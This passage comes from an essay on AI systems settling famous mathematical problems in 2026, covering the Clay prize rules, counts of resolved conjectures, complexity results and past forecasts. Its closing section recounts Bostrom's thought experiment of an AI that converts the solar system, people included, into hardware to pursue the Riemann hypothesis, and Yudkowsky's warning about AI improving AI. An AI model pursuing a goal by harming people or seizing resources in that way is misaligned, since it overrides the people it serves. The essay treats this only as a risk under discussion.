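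De Toffoli and Duede consider the opposite failure, insight without complete proof, at least as serious. Their example is William Thurston's geometrization theorem, a major insight about three-dimensional spaces that came with incomplete proofs. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn warned in 1993 that work of this kind could become a roadblock for others. In De Toffoli and Duede's view, Lean is valuable because it guards against such gaps.

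The unit distance disproof passes their test easily. In September they thought it unclear whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript gave mathematicians any real understanding, but Lei and Ren have since explained the vortex and the waves. By this standard, the problem came closer to being solved during the autumn, although the theorem had not changed. The Riemann proof fails the test more clearly than the case they were writing about, because it has no readable manuscript.

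Tao listed the three results of 20 November in order of how well people had digested them: the Euler equations, then Navier–Stokes, then the Riemann hypothesis. That order also runs from least to most famous. He described Alpöge and his collaborators as having "written" the Euler proof with heavy AI assistance but "generated" the other two. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, on a podcast later that month he faulted current AI proofs for lacking understanding but predicted that teams of people and AI could map thousands of problems at once.

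### How progress could stall while results multiply

Daniel Litt has described how this could go wrong for the whole subject. At a summit at OpenAI in August 2026, Sébastien Bubeck asked him to describe the future that everyone there would like to avoid. Litt assumed that AI would become far better than people at mathematics, and told a story in which progress stalls anyway:

| Year | What happens |
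|---|---|
| 2026 | Papers multiply, but people ask and answer fewer questions on MathOverflow, a website for research mathematicians. Different models solve the same problems. |
| 2027 | Careers still depend on the number of results, so mathematicians feed conjectures to models as if playing a slot machine. Hardly anyone reads the output. People keep unfinished work secret, because a model could complete it from a few key ideas. |
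| 2028 | Cheap formalization exposes and repairs errors in old papers. But formal proofs can differ from the written ones, so mathematicians can trust the statements more than the ideas. |
| From 2029 | Models also build theories and pose conjectures. People direct computing power at questions they find interesting, and it is unclear how anyone trains the next generation. |

Litt stresses that this is not a prediction. The 2026 entry rests on data, but MathOverflow had been declining for years, and he attributes only the fall since early 2025 largely to AI. Part of the 2027 entry had already come true, since several colleagues had told him they no longer discuss work in progress. The rest is extrapolation, and it assumes universities will keep rewarding papers and theorems after these become easy to produce.

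### Truth first, understanding later

One can reply to De Toffoli and Duede that truth comes first and understanding can follow. The Riemann hypothesis is true, so number theorists can build on it without knowing how the proof works, and nobody needs to spend another year looking for a zero off the critical line. People who want to understand the proof have something correct to study and shorten, as Alpöge's colleagues did within days.

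The older example of the four colour theorem supports this reply. Nobody keeps every case of its proof in mind, but few mathematicians would call the problem unsolved. If a problem counted as solved only when people understood the proof, someone would have to decide how many people must understand how much of it.

De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof makes a result certain. They dispute only the word "solved" and what mathematicians ought to value, so the two sides are closer than they sound. The clearest description is that the Riemann hypothesis is proved but not yet understood.

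But somebody has to do the work of understanding a result, as Lei and Ren did for OpenAI's vortex. If universities reward only new theorems, few people will be able to do this work, and Litt's stall will become more likely.

He is more hopeful in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), where he argues that people can deepen their understanding even as new results depend less on it. He writes that proving theorems was only ever a stand-in for what mathematicians want, since a computer could list consequences of the axioms for ever without regard to their meaning. Even a machine that answered the most pressing questions and explained the answers beautifully would not by itself give people understanding. He therefore expects the need for human mathematicians to grow, provided their institutions change what they reward.

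### The Clay prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute has to settle this argument whenever it decides who receives a $1 million Millennium Prize. Its directors approved the current rules in September 2018. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. The solution must also answer the question in the official problem description, which OpenAI's forced Navier–Stokes result does.

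The solution must normally appear in a journal with a named editorial board and expert referees. Alpöge has released code but no paper, so his two-year period has probably not begun. The institute can relax these conditions if its chosen experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. The Lean checks would make that advice easy to give.

Nobody can apply for a prize. The institute watches the field itself because it assumes a plausible solution would be "effectively unmissable". To judge acceptance, it may consider the number and quality of independent articles, books, conferences and awards that discuss or recognize the solution. If it decides to go further, a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, examines the proof. The deliberations stay confidential for fifty years unless the institute's boards agree to release them.

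These rules do not contain the word "understanding", but the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its 4 December statement about the Riemann proof of an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The Institute therefore seems to interpret general acceptance much as De Toffoli and Duede would, and a proof that only programs can follow is unlikely to win the prize.

The prize rules on credit predate results like these. They allow a prize to go to one person or to several solvers or their heirs, and they neither mention AI nor ban the use of a computer. On a plain reading, Claude cannot win, but working with it does not disqualify Alpöge. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a harder case because the company's account names no person who supplied the mathematics.

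One clause directs the institute to consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier, and lets it include those people in the award. On a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa under this clause, since their programme led to the success and an AI cannot receive the prize. The clause could well justify giving the two men a share, but giving them the whole prize would stretch it, because it provides for adding earlier contributors to someone else's award.

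Another clause allows the institute to make no award if it cannot decide on the attribution. It may reconsider only if new information comes to light, and only after two more years. Either the priority dispute over Navier–Stokes or the missing record of the Riemann collaboration could lead the institute to invoke this clause.

The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". Forshaw quotes him in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) as adding, "The conversations are ongoing. We haven't decided." The institute cannot award a Riemann prize before late 2028 unless it changes its rules, which it has the power to do. By then a group of number theorists may have published a readable proof in a journal. That proof could be the first to meet the publication rule, and the institute would have to decide whether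 the group had solved the problem or had explained a solution that Alpöge and Claude had already found.

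## How many famous problems have been settled, and which remain open

When 2026 began, six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were open, and four of them still appear to be. Seven problems are too few to measure how quickly mathematics is changing, so djbinder used a list of the 100 most-discussed open problems in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Of these, 32 were settled within six months. Mathematicians had settled fewer in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in one year.

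### A ranking by mentions in papers

The analysis measures fame by how often papers mention a problem, so the ranking doesn't depend on experts who might favour their own fields. djbinder's description of the wave of results includes both solutions that AI systems found and solutions that people reached with heavy AI assistance. The Riemann hypothesis therefore belongs to the wave, although Levent Alpöge chose the setting for its proof. A stricter rule about autonomy would credit AI with fewer of the 32.

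An older data set offers a rough check on the historical side of the comparison. For AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, researchers collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method common in medical statistics, which treats a conjecture that is still open after 80 years as evidence that it takes at least 80 years to settle. The conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years:

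```
share still open after t years  =  2^(−t/100)

after 34 years:   79 percent open, so 21 of 100 settled
after 56 years:   68 percent open, so 32 of 100 settled
```

At the old rate, about 21 of 100 notable conjectures would have been settled between 1992 and 2025, which is consistent with djbinder's count. Settling 32 would have taken about 56 years. AI Impacts warns that its list is probably biased because it contains only conjectures that people remember, but the bias would have to be very large to explain the difference between 56 years and six months.

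djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. If AI had settled 60 of the 300, the difference would amount to three problems, so it is safest to treat the two shares as about equal. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21 percent, in OpenAI's October release. A rough search of the same release for words such as "disproof" and "counterexample", in 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), turned up only about 50 of the 372 groups, or 13 percent. The share clearly depends on how one recognises a counterexample, but all these figures are well below half.

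### What the count could get wrong

Papers often mention a problem because they rely on a conjectured answer to it. Hundreds of theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and computer scientists cite certain unproved hypotheses to argue that a task is hard. A high rank therefore doesn't show that many people had tried to find a proof. A problem with several names, or no fixed name, will also rank too low if the search misses some of the terms papers use for it.

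The total could count some proofs more than once, because proving one conjecture can settle others. Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis also proves the original Riemann hypothesis, rules out Siegel zeros and implies the Lindelöf hypothesis, which limits how fast the zeta function grows along the critical line. A list with separate entries for all four would count this proof four times. Even so, the total of 32 would fall to the old record of four only if each proof accounted for eight entries on average.

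Whether a problem counts as settled is also a matter of judgment. One of OpenAI's ten August results disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, the claim that certain groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Another improved a limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*, that limit had stood since 1978, but the greatest possible density is still unknown in most dimensions. Only the first result settled a problem, though someone writing a headline might count both.

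The comparison with earlier decades may also understate the human record. A problem solved in 1995 had little time in the period studied to collect mentions as an open problem, and three decades less than one that stayed open until 2026. Unless the ranking corrects for this, it may leave out problems that people solved early. The AI Impacts figures are somewhat reassuring because they measure how long each conjecture stayed open from the date it was proposed.

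ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems differently, by having language models compare pairs of them for importance and combining the judgments in a statistical model. The 6 October edition lists 238 of the 500 problems as open and another 243 as open with some cases solved, so a count that included partial results could be much larger than one that excluded them. OpenAI's release that day addressed 90 of the 500, or 18 percent. That is lower than djbinder's 32 percent, but it covers only one release by one company, and some of the 90 solutions were partial.

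*167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) adds up the problems' ages and gets 26,000 years of waiting, "answered or claimed in nineteen months". This total is more dramatic than a count of problems but less informative, because it ignores how important each problem is. The Riemann hypothesis contributes only 167 years, less than 1 percent, and three forgotten questions from the 1960s would together contribute more.

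### The best-known results

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Outcome | System | Form of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture | Disproved | Internal OpenAI model | Paper, later Lean |
| 10 July | Cycle double cover conjecture | Proved | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Written proof |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture | Disproved | Claude Fable 5 | One explicit formula |
| 1 August | Whether every group is sofic | No | Internal version of Astra | Paper and Lean |
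| 1 August | Connes's rigidity conjecture | Disproved | Internal version of Astra | Paper and Lean |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Blow-up proved | About 10,000 OpenAI agents | Paper and Lean |
| 5 October | 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses | Disproved | Internal Anthropic model, with two computer scientists | Paper |
| 6 October | Unique Games conjecture | Proved | Internal OpenAI model | Paper and Lean |
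| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Proved | Claude, with Alpöge | Lean only |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes without a force | Blow-up proved | Claude, with Alpöge and Buckmaster | Paper and Lean, apart from a numerical file |
| 23 November | VP and VNP | Proved different | Internal Claude model, and OpenAI separately | Papers and Lean |
| 24 November | Exponent of matrix multiplication | Exactly 9/4 | OpenAI | Paper and Lean |
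| 24 November | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Disproved | OpenAI | Proof checked in Lean |

About half of these results are negative, far more than djbinder's figure of one fifth. But the table is a selection of famous cases, and not every negative answer comes from an explicit counterexample. The 3SUM hypothesis, for instance, was refuted by a faster algorithm. The Jacobian formula is the only entry a reader could check by hand in minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

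### Computer science results that specialists did not expect

Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, and the exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. OpenAI proved that this exponent is exactly 9/4, although many researchers had expected 2.

Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists earlier upper limits on the exponent, including these:

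| Year | Source of the method | Exponent at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 |
| 2024 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 |

The limit fell by about 0.005 between 1990 and August 2026, then by 0.121 in October. The October method first worked only for complex numbers, but a later version works for every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations.

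Bill Gasarch had thought that 2.371177 was too ugly to be the final exponent for matrix multiplication, and that 2.25 was pretty enough that it might be. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he recalls expecting either another improvement or a long silence, "perhaps 23 days or 35 days given current AI", that would make him suspect 2.25 was optimal. He had not considered that anyone would prove that it was. The proof covers arithmetic circuits, which compute the answer by arithmetic on the matrix entries. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He had doubted this but had no strong argument for a larger number.

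The polynomial Hirsch conjecture says that any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron can be joined by a path along its edges, with the number of steps limited by a fixed power of the number of faces. OpenAI disproved it. The simplex method solves planning problems by moving from corner to corner along edges, so the disproof means that no rule for choosing the next edge can make it fast on every problem.

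In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts called this one of her field's two big open problems. The other was to solve the same planning problems with an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the data have. OpenAI released such an algorithm on the same day. Together, the results mean that the walk along the edges can be very long, but a different method avoids this difficulty.

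The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The hypothesis was that no algorithm could solve it in time n^c with c below 2, but Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) gave one with exponent 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. According to the corresponding hypothesis, the exponent in the running time could not be lower than 3. The same paper reduced it to 2.9995.

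Ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 1.9992 saves about 1 percent of the steps for a list of a million numbers. The theoretical consequences are much larger. Computer scientists had argued that many other problems have no faster algorithms because a faster algorithm would contradict these hypotheses, and that argument no longer works as stated. Weaker hypotheses, with slightly lower exponents, may still be true and would restore most of the argument. Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

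### P versus NP

The proof that VP and VNP differ is the closest anyone has come to settling whether P and NP differ. Researchers had regarded the VP question as a warm-up since the 1970s. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains why the P versus NP problem remains open. An arithmetic circuit can only add and multiply, and it has to produce the right formula for all possible inputs. An ordinary computer can manipulate zeros and ones in any way, which allows many more shortcuts, and a proof that P and NP differ has to rule out all of them.

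The new bounds are also modest. According to Aaronson, Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n-by-n table needs at least this many steps, ignoring constants:

```
lower bound:         n^((log n)^(1/3))
best known method:   about 2^n
```

When n is one million, the exponent in the first line is only about 2.4. The exponent grows without limit, as the theorem requires, but the first line is still very far from 2^n.

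张 (2026) relays comments from *New Scientist* in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thought the proofs went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford said that P versus NP would still need new methods. Nobody appears to have announced a credible solution to that problem by early December.

### The Hodge conjecture

The solutions of a system of polynomial equations form a shape, often with many dimensions, which topologists describe by features such as its holes. Features that come from smaller algebraic shapes inside it always have a special form, and any feature with that form is called a Hodge class. The Hodge conjecture is that every Hodge class comes from a combination of these smaller shapes. Mathematicians have proved it for shapes with up to three dimensions, but not in general for four or more.

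In September, a few days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI told the *New York Times* it had made substantial progress on another Millennium Prize Problem. AI寒武纪's *OpenAI杀疯了！五天内再破千禧年数学难题，霍奇猜想也要被攻破了？* reported that the work had taken five days, that the company was considering how to release it responsibly, and that the problem was the Hodge conjecture. The Information also published Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*.

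No proof or disproof of the Hodge conjecture seems to have appeared in the almost three months since OpenAI's statement. The idea that the statement referred to Hodge came partly from a post on X, according to 新智元's *突发！OpenAI又拿下一个千禧年难题* (2026). OpenAI's words would fit its quasi-Riemann theorem or its work on elliptic curves equally well, both released in October. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the Hodge conjecture is close to being settled.

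新智元 also suggests that the Hodge conjecture may be false and that AI could use its computing power to find a counterexample. Confirming a counterexample would be hard, because it would require a proof that no combination of algebraic shapes, however complicated their equations, gives a particular Hodge class, and no finite search can prove that.

### The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture

An elliptic curve such as y² = x³ − x has a family of "quadratic twists", which put a whole number d in front of y²:

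```
d = 1:    y² = x³ − x     fractions work only when y = 0
d = 5:   5y² = x³ − x     x = −4/5, y = 6/25 is a solution
```

The solution for d = 5 generates infinitely many others. Some curves need two or more independent solutions to generate the rest. According to the conjecture, a function calculated from the curve's points in the arithmetic of remainders determines how many are needed. The full conjecture also gives an exact formula for the function's leading behaviour.

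Of the four open problems, this one had the clearest progress in 2026. According to 机器之心, two groups of papers in OpenAI's October release together prove the full formula for almost all quadratic twists of every elliptic curve with rational coefficients. One group also proves Dorian Goldfeld's 1979 conjecture, which implies that almost all twists need at most one generating solution. Neither group had a Lean proof when it came out.

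"Almost all" means a share that tends to 100 percent as d grows, which can still leave out infinitely many curves. The theorem could exclude every curve that needs two or more generating solutions, because the share of such curves in each family tends to zero. Mathematicians also know least about these curves. In September, AI寒武纪 reported a rumour that Anthropic was close to proving the whole conjecture, but no such proof seems to have appeared.

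### Yang–Mills existence and mass gap

Physicists use quantum versions of the Yang–Mills equations to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, and their predictions agree well with experiments. Nobody has yet fully defined the four-dimensional theory mathematically. Solving the problem requires constructing the theory, showing that it satisfies the basic requirements of a quantum theory, and proving that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's agents briefly worked on it in September along with the other prize problems. Neither OpenAI nor anyone else seems to have announced comparable progress on it since.

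### Do the settled problems have anything in common?

In early August, Quanta Magazine described answers to Erdős's questions as AI's greatest mathematical successes, and mathematicians were examining what made those questions unusual. By the end of November, AI's successes also included results on fluid equations, the zeros of the zeta function and several central problems in computer science. These successes can no longer be explained by the questions being short and elementary.

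A better candidate explanation is that existing methods were enough, if somebody combined them. Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of moving systems. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, could hardly be further apart. The unit distance disproof and the Riemann proof also combined methods that people had developed separately.

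P versus NP seems different, because complexity theorists have proved that several broad families of methods cannot settle it. Yang–Mills seems different too, since part of the problem is to build the theory. But specialists would have said something similar in October about proving that the matrix exponent is above 2. And people can be confident that existing methods are enough to settle a problem only after a proof exists.

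The problems may also differ in how easily they can be stated formally. The Riemann hypothesis needed no new definitions in Lean, while the Hodge conjecture needs thousands of lines of them. Needing so many definitions makes a solution harder to check, though not necessarily harder to find.

Effort may matter as much as the kind of problem. OpenAI moved agents away from the other prize problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, and nobody outside the company knows how long those agents had worked on Hodge or Yang–Mills. In August, Claude obtained only a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone comparing solved and unsolved problems that month would have wrongly grouped it with the unsolved ones.

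We can't tell which of these explanations is right from two solved prize problems and four open ones. The 68 problems still open in djbinder's top 100 would make a better comparison if the companies disclosed which ones their models had attempted and for how long. Epoch AI tracks the problems that models fail to solve, but only on its own benchmarks, and it did not choose those problems by how often papers mention them.

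## What was forecast, and what the result was expected to signal

In a 1957 talk, the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical ...". He also made three predictions about chess, music and psychology. Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell published the talk in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints all four predictions.

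Simon and Newell were extrapolating from early success. With Clifford Shaw they had written Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. But that book already contained proofs of all 52. According to Boston Review, people revived the deadlines from time to time, but they passed again. Their chess prediction came true in 1997, when a computer beat the world champion. The mathematical prediction came true 28 years late, in 1996, if the Robbins conjecture counts as "important", or 58 years late if it took the unit distance conjecture.

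### The Leibniz Prize

The Fredkin Foundation tried to say in advance what an important theorem would look like. It set up three prizes for automatic theorem proving, and in the mid-1980s it asked the American Mathematical Society (AMS) to run them. The Leibniz Prize was for a "substantial" theorem "in which the computer played a major role". AMS's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* gives the terms:

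- The paper had to suit one of the better journals and also be a candidate for an established AMS prize, or even a Fields Medal.
- The proof had to be at least as sophisticated as the proofs of classical theorems were when they first appeared. One example was the fundamental theorem of algebra, which guarantees that polynomial equations have solutions in complex numbers.
- The program's part could not be merely auxiliary. It might supply a new technique, an original definition, a useful intermediate result, or something nobody could yet foresee.

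Lawrence Wos and Steve Winker won one of the smaller prizes in 1983, and McCune later completed their work on the Robbins conjecture. The society lists no winner of the Leibniz Prize. The prizes have since lost their funding, and the society plans no further awards.

McCune's proof would probably have failed the first condition, because hardly anything depended on the theorem. There is a good case that the unit distance disproof meets all three conditions, and a better case for OpenAI's quasi-Riemann theorem. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) judged that theorem worthy of a Fields Medal if a person had proved it. The Riemann proof might also have qualified, because the terms do not require the computer to work alone and include nothing about whether people must understand the proof.

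### Forecasts for the Millennium problems

Later forecasters were far more cautious than Simon and Newell. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and the dates they got were roughly two decades too late. The combined answers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by 2050, and of proving theorems that top journals would publish by about 2045.

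*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy institutes who make monthly forecasts about AI. In August and September 2025, the organisers asked them how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem". The median forecasts were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50 percent and another quarter giving 10 percent or less.

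Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explained his figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. The largest influence on him was a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that a solution might be a year and a half away. Hassabis was talking about his own company, but he was nearly right about the date, since OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 20 months later. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute had said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

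Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better:

```
if the event happens by 2030:         20% scores 0.64      40% scores 0.36
if it does not happen by 2027:        10% scores 0.01       2% scores 0.0004
```

Mayland's forecast will probably prove more accurate than the median forecast on both dates, despite the results of 2026. The question requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to recognise the solution, and Mayland almost ruled out 2027 because of the institute's two-year wait.

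A single event cannot show that a 20 percent forecast was wrong, since one in five such events should happen. The forecasts are more troubling alongside the many other conjectures resolved in 2026, because the errors were mostly in the same direction.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, the expected date for an AI to resolve a Millennium problem even moved later. The question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, the median forecast was December 2033, with a 39 percent chance of a solution before 2030. By June 2026, a month after the unit distance disproof, the median was December 2035 and the chance had fallen to about 27 percent. Only 17 people had made forecasts by then, so a few new forecasters or old forecasts that were never updated could account for the shift.

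Questions with simpler wording attracted very different numbers:

- clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, set a deadline of July 2025. The 73 forecasters settled on 1 percent and were right.
- isinlor (2020), in *Next Millenium Prize Problem Solved by AI*, set no such early deadline. In November 2025 the forecast was 38 percent, and AI did settle the next problem.
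- Manifold, a site where people bet play money, had two almost identical markets by the same author in July 2025. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 31 percent for 2025–2029, while *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55 percent.

The two Manifold markets differed mainly in how they divided the years after 2029, yet their prices were 24 points apart. This suggests that a single price from a small market is weak evidence.

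### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

In the final week before the announcement, forecasts still put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis far in the future. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the Metaculus forecast from just before the announcement. Mowshowitz warns that many participants do not keep their entries up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than the chart implies. The table also includes two Manifold markets, *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* and *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*.

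| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1 percent that an AI would write out a proof by the end of the year | Right |
| December 2025 | 5 percent that OpenAI would find the first proof before 2027 | Right about OpenAI, but Alpöge and Claude had a proof by then |
| July 2026 | Metaculus: a proof in the 2040s | At least 14 years too late |
| Autumn 2026 | Terence Tao: people and AI together might prove it by 2050 | They did, within weeks |
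| November 2026 | Metaculus: a proof in about 2035 | About nine years too late |
| November 2026 | Claude: 0.05 percent within a window of 40 days | Badly wrong |

Tao made his remark on the Numberphile podcast after OpenAI's quasi-Riemann theorem, which he called the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years, according to TechSpot. The 2026 proof was joint work and came before 2050, as he had predicted, but nobody who heard him would have expected it before Christmas.

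Claude had called any estimate above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". Yet the slow human forecast gave a proof an even chance of arriving within nine years, which implies about a 0.8 percent chance for a 40-day window if a proof is equally likely in every month. Claude was therefore much more confident that no proof would arrive than this forecast could justify. Claude later decided its worst mistake was overlooking that somebody who asks such a question may be asking because the event has already happened.

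### A market that any answer could still win

*Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, also on Manifold, shows how much can depend on wording. In October 2025 its prices were 86 percent for no proof, 8 percent for collaboration between people and AI, 3 percent for an AI model and 3 percent for people alone. A proof counts only if it passes peer review, appears in a prestigious journal and wins recognition from leading experts. Alpöge has released Lean code and no paper, so in December 2026 every answer still had a way to win:

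- **No proof** wins if no journal publishes one in time.
- **Human–AI collaboration** wins if Alpöge publishes a readable version.
- **AI model** wins if whoever settles the market decides that Claude did the essential work.
- **Pure human effort** wins if Alessandro Masullo repairs his draft and gets it into a journal first.

Even a trader who knew in October 2025 exactly what would happen on 20 November 2026 would not have known which answer to buy.

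Other traders were betting on when the Clay Mathematics Institute would next award a prize. Octagon AI, which analyses such markets, reports that the price for an award before 2028 dropped from 40 to 16 percent on 10 February 2026, which it attributes to a lack of news about any solution. Even 16 percent was high, given the two-year wait.

Some forecasts that seem slow were sensible estimates of how long journals and committees would take. That does not explain the forecasts in Grace and colleagues' survey, which was about what AI would be able to do, or those of the many experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel who based their arguments on the mathematics.

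### Why most forecasts were too slow

The panel disagreed about what Olympiad results showed. Experts who gave high probabilities cited the gold-medal scores of 2025 as a sign of rapid progress. A mathematician on the other side replied that contest problems take gifted students an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. The distinction is correct, but it led to the worse forecast. Nobody had a good way to estimate from contest scores how soon an open problem would be solved. *Hurtling Through 2026*, a set of forecasts for that year, set solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad as its lower target in mathematics. Companies announced perfect Olympiad scores in July, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed less than two months later.

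Simon and Newell had also extrapolated from theorems with known proofs, and they were decades too early. AI began solving open problems most of a century after their work, but only about a year after the Olympiad golds of 2025. Given that difference, there is little reason to trust any particular estimate of how soon success on open problems follows success on solved ones.

Many of the pessimists believed the Millennium problems needed new concepts. Some doubted that language models could ever produce such concepts and thought AI would need entirely new architectures. They may have been right about the models of 2025. LEAP quotes an expert who thought AI could get new results from known techniques, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. This expert underestimated how far known techniques could go. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a strategy close to one that people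 had already developed, and the Riemann proof appears to combine existing theories.

*The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, June 2026) reported new results on fluids that seemed to challenge AI's promise and favour a more human approach. That approach proved fruitful, but within three months OpenAI's agents had taken a similar one.

History also held the estimates down. Many pessimists pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one solution in five years is

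```
1 − e^(−5/25)  ≈  18 percent
```

which is close to the 20 percent that the median expert gave to AI for 2030. This may be a coincidence, since a forecaster could reach 20 percent by expecting rapid progress and then allowing for the Clay institute's delay. But a forecast that mainly follows the historical rate leaves little room for AI to change it. Mayland rejected "one in 25 years" as a rate because the problems were much older than the prizes, but he still went higher than the median after weighing the progress of AI.

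Most forecasters also had to base their estimates on public models. The Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model that OpenAI had begun training only days earlier, so no one could have predicted it from benchmarks. Hassabis knew what his company was working on, which may be why his estimate was better than the panel's.

Expertise in forecasting did not help much either. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5 percent, and the experts' was 20.4 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* had also found the two groups about even in an earlier contest. In that contest, 169 people made forecasts in 2022, and the institute later scored 38 of the questions.

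### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis and which turns the solar system, including its people, into computing hardware to do so. He used the example to show how a harmless goal could lead a very powerful machine to disaster. Claude's 2026 proof of the hypothesis does not test that argument, because Claude was far less powerful than Bostrom's machine. It does show that the task needs far less power than his example might suggest.

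The association persisted into 2026, when Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* described how its writer had casually named the hypothesis as an open question, then wondered what puzzle could be so hard that only "a truly formidable superintelligence" could resolve it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, took the proof as a warning. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the canary in the coal mine for dangerous AI. He argued that because the target was chosen beforehand, the result can't be dismissed as AI picking off famous problems that happened to suit it. He also argued that the methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. He compared the news to a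 private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is too weak for a bomb but could be enriched further by the same process.

The first part is persuasive but incomplete. Bostrom's book is evidence that people named the hypothesis long before, and Alpöge did not choose an obscure target. But Claude and OpenAI's agents had tried several of the prize problems, and most are still open, so which famous problem was solved first depended partly on what AI was able to solve.

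How much a proof implies about AI's wider abilities depends on how closely other work resembles mathematics. Optimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave the subject's clear structure and checkable answers as reasons to expect success, so success implies less about work whose answers can't be checked quickly. The institute also quotes Mayland, who cited Moravec's paradox to warn against assuming that a Millennium problem must be hard for AI. The paradox is that machines can excel at things people find hard and fail at things people find trivial, such as moving objects. By the same reasoning, an AI that solves a Millennium problem may still fail at tasks people find easier.

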